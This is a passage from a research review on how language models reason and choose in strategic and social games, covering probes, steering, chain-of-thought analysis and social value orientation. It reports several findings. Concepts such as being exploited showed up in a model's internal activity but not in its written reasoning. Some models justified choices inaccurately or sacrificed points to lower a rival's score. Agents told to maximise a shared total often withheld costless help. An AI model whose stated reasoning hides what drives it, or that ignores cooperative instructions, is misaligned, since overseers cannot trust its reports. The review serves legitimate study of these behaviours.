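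The estimates therefore affect play, but only weakly. The models may be bad at turning a good estimate into an action. They may also rely on a richer representation of the opponent that the probe's direction only partly captures, in which case steering would understate its influence. The payoff comparison doesn't depend on this question because it doesn't change the model. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

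Newer models do better in simple games. In 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by best-responding to its stated beliefs. The researchers could use only stated beliefs for this model because the company does not give access to its internal activity.

The matrix games are a limited test of whether models understand interdependence. The opponents chose with fixed probabilities and never reacted, although the model was warned in the prompt that players might adapt. A model that hedged against a change of strategy would have lost points. The researchers also generated both sides' past moves at random, so the model had not played the earlier rounds itself. Some of the games were zero-sum, including those used to test knowledge of the Nash equilibrium. The payoff tables behind the 95% result were not zero-sum, but the opponent's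 payoffs did not affect its moves, so a model could ignore them and still play perfectly.

### Reasoning about the other player's reasoning

An opponent that thinks about the game is harder to predict, because its choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. Level-*k* theory classifies players by how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

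To test this, a researcher needs a game in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents four such games. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and get that many points, plus 24 for naming exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for naming exactly 1 less. Level 0 picks the highest number, 70. Level 1 picks the best response to 70, which is 68 and earns 92 points. Level 2 picks 66, the best response to 68, and each further level goes down by 2, reaching 50 at level 10. In another game, with five players in a ring, the correct sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so a model can't get it right by subtracting the same number each time.

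Four models played these games, with reasoning switched on where available. In one condition, a description told them how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, they saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some random noise. The table gives the range across the four models for how often they chose exactly the right move, using the least noisy version of the past moves:

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past moves |
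|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, the move they expected in their written reasoning and the move they made almost always matched in depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for the low end of every range in that column. Each best response it worked out was correct, but beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step too early. Llama, by contrast, had a good estimate but failed at the single step from estimate to action.

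Working out an opponent's level from its past moves was much harder, though the difficulty varied by game. Under the noise formula Zhang and Sarkar used, a level-1 opponent plays its best response about 96% of the time in the number game but only about 41% in the division game. The correct level is still the most likely one in the division game, but a model has to weigh the evidence to find it instead of reading off a repeated number. The division game is also the closest of the four to a negotiation.

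In this condition too, models' actions did not always match their beliefs about the opponent. With noisier histories they matched at no level, and even with the clearest histories they did not match at the lowest and highest levels. Models correctly identified a level-0 opponent but then reasoned several steps too far. When the right answer required the deepest reasoning, they again identified the opponent correctly but chose the level-0 default in 64 of 80 trials.

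Models did better in trials where their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3% in those trials and 19.3% in the rest. This may not be cause and effect, since such reasoning may be easier to produce when the opponent's pattern is clear.

### Acting on what another player knows

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), Ackerman tested theory of mind through actions alone. Two teams of two watch objects move between containers in a room, and players sometimes leave and miss a change. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that, the model can ask someone for information or tell someone something, with a half-point deduction for either, or pass with no deduction.

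Suppose the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate must name what is in the bag, the model should spend half a point to tell them about the ball. If the teammate had stayed and seen the switch, telling them would waste half a point. If an opponent has to answer, the model should pass or lie. A model that helps everyone or nobody will therefore do badly.

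Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Several newer ones matched the ten human participants at tracking what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at noticing that they might have missed something. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every part of the test. Reasoning helped most with withholding information. Without it, models tended to tell the answerer the truth even when that was useless or helped the other team.

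Two control experiments with the more capable models, again without reasoning, help show where the models fail. When Ackerman asked them what a misinformed teammate believed, 99.7% of their answers were correct. When they had to choose an action depending on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they were right only 64.3% of the time. Replacing the story with a plain list of what each player knew raised their accuracy to 97.4%, so the models could choose well when the relevant facts were stated directly.

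Stating the facts helped here, but writing the decoded estimate into the prompt did not reliably help Llama and the other models in Sobotka and colleagues' games. This may be because Ackerman's list was always correct and a simple rule led from it to the right action, whereas a player in a matrix game still has to multiply an uncertain estimate by the payoffs and compare the results.

### Task, model or measure

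Whether models could reason in writing before acting explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. GPT-4 and Llama had to answer immediately in the games where they ignored their own predictions. Zhang and Sarkar let models reason first and found that their actions closely matched their beliefs. Ackerman's comparison is the best evidence because it includes the same models with reasoning on and off. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could use a scratchpad, mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

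Although the models in the level-*k* games could reason, they often failed to infer an opponent's level from its moves. Inferring the level is harder than responding to one they already know, and in real interactions nobody tells them the opponent's level.

The studies also measure different things. Zhang and Sarkar check whether a move fits the expectation a model has just written down, so a model that acts consistently on a wrong expectation scores well. Sobotka and colleagues count lost points, so a model with an accurate estimate can still score badly if it chooses inconsistently. Zhang and Sarkar do not test whether the written reasoning caused the move, and they rely on a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extract the expectations from the text.

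Faulty measurement can make a gap appear where none exists. The length limit that spoiled some of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's earlier results also affected a game in which two players try to say the same word. In that game, 35.7% of the recorded moves were processing errors, each of which would look like a failure to anticipate the partner.

A model's habit can also look like a response to its opponent. In the same audit's bluffing game, a model's own typical rate of bluffing predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories tested. A model with a fixed habit might do well against one opponent by luck, so a test needs several opponents that require different play.

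Partners that react to an agent's moves are the most important case for cooperation, but there is little evidence on how agents handle them. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model that did so well against fixed opponents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, which copied the model's previous move. The model predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but earned 4.8 points per round less than the best possible play. To play well against such a partner, an agent must also account for how its own choices change the partner's later moves.

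## What stated reasons and internal activity reveal about a choice

Many agents write out their reasoning before they choose, but that text doesn't necessarily show understanding. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma writes "we both gain by cooperating" and then cooperates. The sentence is true, but it isn't enough reason to cooperate, because the agent would still earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The agent could also have repeated the sentence from its training text without comparing any payoffs.

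An agent's stated reason for a choice is good evidence only if the reason is correct for the game at hand, the choice follows from it, and the agent would have chosen differently without it. Researchers need a different method to check each condition.

### Labelling reasons with a second model

Experiments produce thousands of chains of thought, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge marks which justifications from a fixed list of possible ones appear in each chain of thought. Researchers then compare how often each justification appears across models or conditions.

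Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used this method on a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined one of two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by 60% and was shared equally. One of the groups let members reward or punish each other. The prompt did not give the agents a goal. GPT-4o then sorted the agents' reasons under headings such as payoff maximisation, free-riding and social norms.

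Agents that kept cooperation high used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation collapsed. Those whose cooperation collapsed appealed more often to Nash equilibrium (by 32.3 points) and free-riding (by 28.2 points). The stated reasons therefore matched the behaviour, but the labels given to them do not show whether the reasoning was correct. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven agents are in the group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner, so contributing lowers the agent's own payoff unless rewards from other members, which the model also mentioned, make up the loss.

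Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check models' texts for 15 kinds of justification. When contracts or repeated play made cooperation worthwhile, models mostly justified cooperating by citing their own payoff and equilibrium reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used 17 categories and told models how similar their partner was to them. Models again cited their own payoff in every condition and rarely mentioned the group's total. As similarity rose, they relied more on "superrationality", the argument that a similar partner will probably make the same choice, so cooperating makes mutual cooperation likely. This argument appeared in up to 96% of texts.

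Such labels can help distinguish strategic cooperation from kindness, especially when the agent also stops cooperating once doing so no longer benefits it. But Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, so some mentions of self-interest may just repeat the prompt. The judge can also make mistakes, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support its use by citing earlier studies in which models and people largely agreed. Even a perfect judge could identify only the reasons stated in a text, not whether they influenced the choice.

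### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An agent's reasoning may not support its stated decision, or the agent may state one decision and submit another. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured both failures in Texas Hold'em poker.

Poker makes this possible because much of the reasoning is a comparison of two numbers. Equity is the hand's chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. In the main diagnostic, agents wrote both numbers, a rule and a decision on separate lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang could then compare the stated equity with an estimate from 500 simulated deals, the decision with the rule, and the submitted action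 with the decision.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted action differed from stated decision | 0.7% of decisions | 1.4% of decisions |
| Poor estimate of equity | 37.8% of errors | 51.5% of errors |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% of errors | 8.4% of errors |
| Borderline case | 28.8% of errors | 40.1% of errors |

Agents almost always did what they said they would do. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", had found apparent mismatches in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions. Most were false positives, because Haiku often mentioned several moves in its reasoning before settling on one.

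The failures came earlier, in the estimates and in the step from reasoning to decision. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, so under the rule it should have raised. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such departures, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

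Wang treats these departures as invalid inferences, but the rule came from the prompt and is crude. When a player can check for free, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. A model that doesn't raise may be using better poker judgement than the rule, in which case its written reasoning is incomplete rather than illogical. Because the rule requires so many raises, a model also has few chances to be too bold, which may explain part of the one-sided pattern.

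Agents' actions probably match their stated decisions in mixed-motive games too, because submitting a decision doesn't depend on how the payoffs are linked. It is harder to check whether the decision follows from the reasoning in these games. In poker, an agent can ignore joint gains because one player's chips come from the others, but in a prisoner's dilemma, the right conclusion depends on what the agent expects and how much weight it gives the partner's points.

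A researcher could still build a similar check by asking for both numbers. With the payoffs used earlier, let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates and *w* the weight on the partner's points. Cooperating is then better when

*w* > (1 + *p*) / (4 − *p*).

An agent that puts *p* at one half and *w* at 0.3 should defect, since the threshold is about 0.43. If an agent's stated reason is "We both gain by cooperating", we can't tell whether its choice follows from that reason, because the reason includes neither number.

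### Whether the written reasoning changes the choice

A model's choice can fit its written reasoning even if the model chose before it started writing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested for this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, played 250 games of 30 rounds against partners with fixed strategies. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to cooperate or defect if it had to answer immediately.

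The model's reasoning affected its choice, sometimes for the worse. The choice typically settled only after 98% of the reasoning. Against a partner that always cooperates, the best reply is to defect, and the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.27 before reasoning to 0.83 afterwards. Against tit-for-tat, where the best action is to cooperate, its probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ultimately misidentified its partner, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the text. Deleting single sentences from the reasoning also changed what the model was likely to write later.

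The written reasoning was still incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is disposed to write. In 73.9% of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in this readout but not in the written reasoning. For a group of words that included "sucker" and "vulnerable", the figure was 96.9%. A judge that read only the text would have missed any such concern about being exploited.

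These percentages may overstate how much the model left out. The method lists 20 candidate words at every position, so a long text gives each word many chances to be listed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing the hidden concepts changed the choices.

### Finding a feature for giving and changing it

To show that something inside a model causes a choice, researchers have to change it and see what happens. They usually record the model's internal activity on two prompts that differ in one respect, then subtract one record from the other. The difference is called a direction. They can steer the model by adding this direction during a new run, or copy selected values from one run into the other, which is called patching. Any large disturbance might alter an answer, so they also make random changes of similar size for comparison. They then try the same change in other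 games.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt. It gave 49.1% when told it was a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when told it was a "selfish" one.

They then broke the internal difference into features using sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. If **δ** is the difference in activity between the generous and selfish runs and **d** is a feature's direction, the feature's score is **δ** · **d**, which measures how much of the difference lies along that direction. They kept the features whose scores had the same sign across nine pairs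 of prompts with varied wording and sums, then selected the 2,048 whose average scores were largest in absolute value.

One subset of 328 features was more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in quick judgements. Replacing these features' values in the generous-prompt run with their values from the selfish-prompt run lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen candidate features that fitted neither type of task lowered it by 0.6 points. The subset therefore affects giving, though it accounts for less than half of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

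A steering pattern built from 655 of the features also worked in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner and depends on the partner to return some. Steering toward generosity raised the share invested from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering away from it lowered the share to 2.8%. Contributions in a public goods game moved the same way. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the steering did not simply make the model write larger numbers.

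This transfer is strong evidence of a shared cause, which may be a norm of equal shares rather than kindness. In the ultimatum game, steering toward generosity also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as responder. A responder who cared more about the proposer should instead accept lower offers, because a refusal costs the proposer money too.

In a dictator game, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the recipient got for each unit given. Steering the model toward generosity raised giving whether the recipient got four units or a quarter of a unit, and they report similar results at a tenth. If the model were maximizing its own money plus *w* times the recipient's, giving would be worthwhile at four units when *w* was above 0.25, but at a tenth only when *w* was above 10. A feature that increases giving across this range seems to reflect a readiness to share more than a calculation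 of what sharing achieves, though a strong wish for equal final amounts could also explain the results.

### A circuit that responds to the word "Cooperate"

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) investigates the source of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of four models played each other for 50 rounds, instructed to maximise their own total payoff. When they had to answer without reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2%.

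The larger models were not necessarily making a mistake by cooperating. The paper treats this cooperation as a failure to play the Nash equilibrium of a single round, but cooperation can also be an equilibrium when the game is repeated with no announced end.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tracked the choice as it formed using the logit lens, which turns the activity after each layer into probabilities for "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the 8B model, "Defect" led for the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, but fell to 39% at the final layer. In Llama-70B and Qwen-72B, it also rose late, to 97%, but finished at 82% and 59%. The researchers call this late rise a cooperative override.

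They also argue that the final probabilities match how much the models cooperate when they reason in writing, but their results contradict this. Llama-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, yet it defected in almost every round when it reasoned in writing. The probabilities better match the choices the models made without written reasoning.

A causal test fixed the amount of activity along one direction from layer 22 of the 8B model just before the answer. The probability of cooperation rose steadily as this amount increased from −30 to +30. Without any change to the activity, the probability was 0.39. The test also included three directions found by repeating the extraction on fresh prompts, and three random directions.

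| Direction | Probability of cooperating at −30 | At +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Three repeat extractions | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.51 |
| First random direction | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Second random direction | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Third random direction | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the random effects as erratic and conclude that the original direction is special. But two of the three random directions moved the probability by 0.68 and 0.82, almost as much as the original. They moved it the opposite way, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so this is weak evidence that the original is special. The original may still differ in how smoothly it changes the probability between the two extremes, which the paper does not report for the random directions.

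The repeat extractions produced directions that closely agreed with one another but were almost at right angles to the original, which raises a further doubt. The experiment shows that activity in layer 22 can control the choice, but it is weaker evidence that the model has one particular direction for cooperation.

The original direction transferred only partly to other games. In the stag hunt, the change that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma pushed the model toward hunting hare, which gives up the joint gain. The direction did not steadily control play in the Battle of the Sexes, and it did not control play at all in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had more success steering altruism, which increased generous or cooperative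 play across six games.

The clearest result came when Circle and Square replaced Cooperate and Defect as labels. Cooperation among the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late rise disappeared in the 8B model. Doubling every payoff and adding one, which leaves the incentives unchanged, had little effect as long as the original words stayed. In six new social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds. A player working from the payoffs would have had no reason to treat Circle differently from Cooperate, so the circuit looks like a learned response to certain words.

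### An experiment that would show a grasp of the payoffs

A feature that causes cooperation could encode kindness, a sharing norm or a habit. To find one that represents the link between the players' payoffs, researchers would have to change that link while keeping the wording the same.

Suppose two games both use the labels Circle and Square. In the first, Circle takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 10, while Square does nothing. In the second, the two actions swap effects. A feature tied to the word Circle would behave the same way in both games, whereas a feature tied to the partner's payoff would track whichever action helps the partner. In a third game, where neither action affects the partner, the payoff feature should indicate no benefit.

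Researchers would identify the feature in one set of games and test it in others with new labels, stories and numbers. As a control, they would train the same kind of probe on the raw payoff table, much as Sobotka and colleagues trained one on the record of play.

The next step would be to copy the feature's activity from the first game into a run of the second. A model told to maximise the joint total should then switch from Square to Circle, as if Circle were still the helpful action. Random changes of the same size should not reliably cause this switch. A model told to maximise only its own points should not give up points in either game, but the feature should still track which action would help the partner. That result would distinguish knowing how a choice affects the other player from giving weight to that effect.

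## How much weight agents give to the other side's result

An agent's choice in a prisoner's dilemma depends both on the weight it gives the partner's points and on what it expects the partner to do. To measure the weight alone, researchers have the agent divide points between itself and a recipient who has no move. The agent has nothing to predict, so any points it gives up show how much weight it gives the recipient's result.

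### Turning choices into an angle

A common test of this kind is the slider measure of social value orientation, which the psychologists Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011. It has six lists, each with nine ways to allocate points to oneself and another person. One list runs from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 85 each. Someone who chooses 85 each over the first option gives up 15 points so that the other person gets 35 more. People will prefer this if they value the other person's points at more than 15/35, or about 0.43, of their own.

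Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, use the standard formula to turn the six choices into an angle:

tan(angle) = (mean given to the other − 50) / (mean kept − 50).

An angle above 57.15° counts as altruistic, 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. Three pure cases show how the scale works:

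| Mean kept | Mean given | Tangent | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 35/35 = 1 | 45° | Prosocial |
| 100 | 50 | 0/50 = 0 | 0° | Individualistic |
| 85 | 15 | −35/35 = −1 | −45° | Competitive |

Nobody can reach −45° on the real lists. A person who always chooses the largest lead over the other person scores about −16°, because some lists offer no option with a large lead. A person who cares only about their own points scores between −8° and 8°, depending on what they choose in the one list where every option gives them the same points. The competitive category begins at −12.04°, halfway between −16° and −8°.

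In Saponara and colleagues' human comparison group, the most common angles were 35°, 37° and 8°. A person gets 8° by maximising their own points and being generous only when it loses them no points. A person gets 37° either by always choosing the most equal option or by choosing the largest total and keeping the bigger share when the totals are nearly the same, so that angle doesn't show whether they want equality or the best joint result.

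### What models choose when nothing depends on the other side

*Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this test on language models. The researchers told models to adopt one of the four orientations and used the slider to check whether their choices matched. The models tended toward moderate orientations.

Saponara and colleagues measured eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, without assigning them an orientation. The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers calculated the angles from the probability of each option. Each model's average angle fell between 8° and 37°. By human standards, the models ranged from self-interested to prosocial, and none was competitive on average.

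The angles depended on how the question was asked, though. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered the average angle across the models but raised GPT-5.4's.

Results are similar in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models split sums under varied system prompts, amounts and units, with ten neutral wordings of the task. Most of the models usually gave half, while people give about 28% on average. When models did not split evenly, they mostly gave more than half, although Qwen tended to keep more. Gemini gave much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

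A fixed weight on the other player's money can't explain an even split. Each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar, so a player should keep everything if the weight is below one and give everything away if it is above one. An even split makes more sense if the player dislikes unequal results. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt model this dislike by subtracting α from the player's payoff for each dollar the player is behind and β for each dollar ahead. A player who is ahead gains from giving away a dollar if β is above 0.5, because the gift narrows the gap by two dollars.

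*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses ultimatum games to estimate a Gemma model's aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.542 and to being behind (α) at 0.454. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead. The estimate of β is just high enough to predict an even split, but a generous offer in an ultimatum game can also be a way to avoid refusal. The estimate of α fits the model's behaviour poorly, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula it implies refusing offers below about 24% of the sum, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer.

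### Giving a model a person's orientation

A model without a stable orientation of its own may still be able to predict how a person with a given orientation would act. Saponara and colleagues tested this with the centipede game. Two players take turns, and a shared pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. If the first player takes immediately, they get 30 points and the second player gets 10. If both pass once and the first player then takes, they get 90 and 30. After six passes in total, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. If both players are self-interested and reason backward from the end, the first player takes immediately, and both miss the larger payoffs.

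Models without an assigned orientation differed widely. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-9B took at nearly every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split at the end, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. The slider angles did not predict these differences.

The researchers then added a real participant's six slider choices, and the resulting angle and category, to the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was. The average error in predicting how often people take fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version that ends with an equal split.

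That is a real improvement, but from a poor starting point. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at each turn still matched human play more closely than six of the eight models did.

The last turn of that version gives the most informative result. On earlier turns, a higher angle made the models less likely to take, since passing lets the pot grow. On the last turn, taking pays 180 and 60 while passing destroys the whole pot, so taking is better for both players, and a higher angle made the models slightly more likely to take. Taken together, the models responded to what the action did to the other player, since a model that simply associated "prosocial" with passing would have passed more.

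However, a model can match people's play without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people's play in the equal-split version and was one of the two models that did better than a coin flip in the other version, yet it passed a comprehension test about the rules less than 23% of the time.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had already assigned angles to agents in Port of Mars, a game about a shared settlement, when Saponara and colleagues described this kind of conditioning as new in strategic play. Agents with low angles played for their own points and rejected more trades than agents with high angles.

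### Generous allocations, selfish games

Measuring orientation would be especially useful if it explained why some models cooperate much more than others. Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests whether the weight a model gives to others' results in allocation tasks carries over to social dilemmas.

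They gave three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, fifteen sets of allocation choices and three kinds of dilemma. In the dilemmas, the prompt disclosed the rule that the scripted partner would follow, so the models did not have to guess what it would do. Leaving out a term for environmental effects, the researchers described the value of an outcome as

*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *e*|*X* − *Y*|,

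where *X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is the partner's, *m* is the importance of money, *a* is the partner's share of that importance, and *e* is the dislike of a gap. The weight on the partner's payoff relative to the model's own is *a*/(1 − *a*), apart from any concern about the gap.

A model might also contribute little because it plans only one round ahead, repeats its last move or makes random errors. Abels and colleagues estimated these tendencies together with the preferences so that such behavior would be less likely to look like selfishness.

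In the allocation tasks, all three models valued a partner's point about as much as their own (*a* was about one half). In every dilemma, they gave the partner's points almost no weight (*a* was close to zero). Their dislike of unequal payoffs was near zero in both settings. This differs from the even splits in dictator games, but those came from different models and tasks.

In the last round of each game, with no later rounds to plan for, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted from their allocation choices. Their partners still did fairly well in two of the dilemmas. In one, contributing enough to prevent a shared loss protected both players. In the other, taking too much from a common resource lowered the taker's own return. When the players' interests overlap like this, a good result for the partner is weak evidence of concern for the partner.

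When told to care only about the partner's money, the models played the dilemmas with an average *a* of 0.93, compared with 0.05 when told to care only about their own. The low values without instructions therefore can't be due to an inability to favour a partner. One possible explanation is that the models respond to a plain allocation as a question about fairness, but to a game with rounds and contributions as something to win.

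### Giving up points to stay ahead

An agent that ignores the other side and one that wants to beat it often make the same choice. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) assigns orientations to the leaders of a simulated fishing community. It describes an individualistic person as largely indifferent to others' outcomes, and a competitive one as also trying to make them worse. To distinguish the two, researchers need options in which more points for oneself mean a smaller lead. In one slider list, the options run from 85 points for the agent and 15 for the other side to 100 for the agent and 50 for the other side. An indifferent agent takes 100, whereas a competitive one may give up 15 points to increase its lead from 50 to 70.

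Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for such choices in eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. The researchers used three payoff tables. Here the chooser's points come first, with its lead in brackets:

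| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

In the "increasing gap" table, the chooser's lead grows from −2 to 5 as its own points fall from 5 to −1. Earning more and getting further ahead therefore conflict at every step, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues write that they agree. This conflict makes the table the best of the three for detecting a wish to be ahead. The gap in the "constant" table also varies, because option A leaves the chooser behind.

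Option A gives both models the most points in every table. An agent should choose it if it cares only about its own points or gives any positive weight to the other model's. In the constant-gap table, the gap is 2 points either way, so a simple dislike of inequality can't justify choosing B. Choosing B makes sense only for an agent that dislikes being behind or gives the other model's points a weight below −0.2.

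Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless chose B every time in that table. Claude called B a "positive-sum outcome" because both models gained, and also mentioned its "competitive edge". But both would have scored higher with A, which gives 5 and 7 points instead of 4 and 2.

GPT-5-mini gave a more accurate account of a similar choice. It noted that A would earn it the most but leave it behind, and that B, C and D all offered the same lead. It then chose B. It had read the payoffs correctly, so its choice reflects its orientation more than a lack of ability.

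Claude and DeepSeek also kept to B in the increasing-gap table, where C and D offered larger leads. They gave up one point to be ahead but did not give up more for a bigger lead. They may have a mild wish to win, or they may only dislike being behind. Adding an option that gives each side 4.5 points would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that only dislikes being behind would prefer it to B.

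Some models even seemed to give up points to lower the other side's score. In one conversation, Qwen3-30B lost 4 points by switching from A to C after seeing an aggressive move. B would have given it 3 more points than C and the same lead over the other model. C's only advantage over B was that it lowered the other model's score, though the switch may have been a mistake.

The three scores in *neuralFOMO* measure points, not motives. "Self-first" is the share of available points that the model gave up, so a high value means less concern for its own points, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret a high value as more self-interest. "Gap-focus" measures the size of the lead, and "peer-reduce" measures how far the other model's points fall below their maximum. The researchers call Mistral cooperative because it reliably chooses B and talks about fairness, yet they treat the same choice by Claude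 and DeepSeek as disguised competition.

The prompt also presented the task as a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly compared the two models, so some models may have treated finishing first as the goal. Offering the same four options without any ranking would show how much of the effect comes from this framing.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a simulated company in which agents were told to pursue the group's result and lost nothing by helping each other, so even an agent with no concern for others had no selfish reason to refuse. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds, each with two tasks at a time. Each task required four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Senders kept their own copy,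 and a public directory showed who held what.

Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, but every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. Sending information helped the total without changing the sender's revenue, so an agent that gave any positive weight to the others' results had reason to send it. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting at once.

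To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer them. When the system answered every request, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the program's 204:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
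|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

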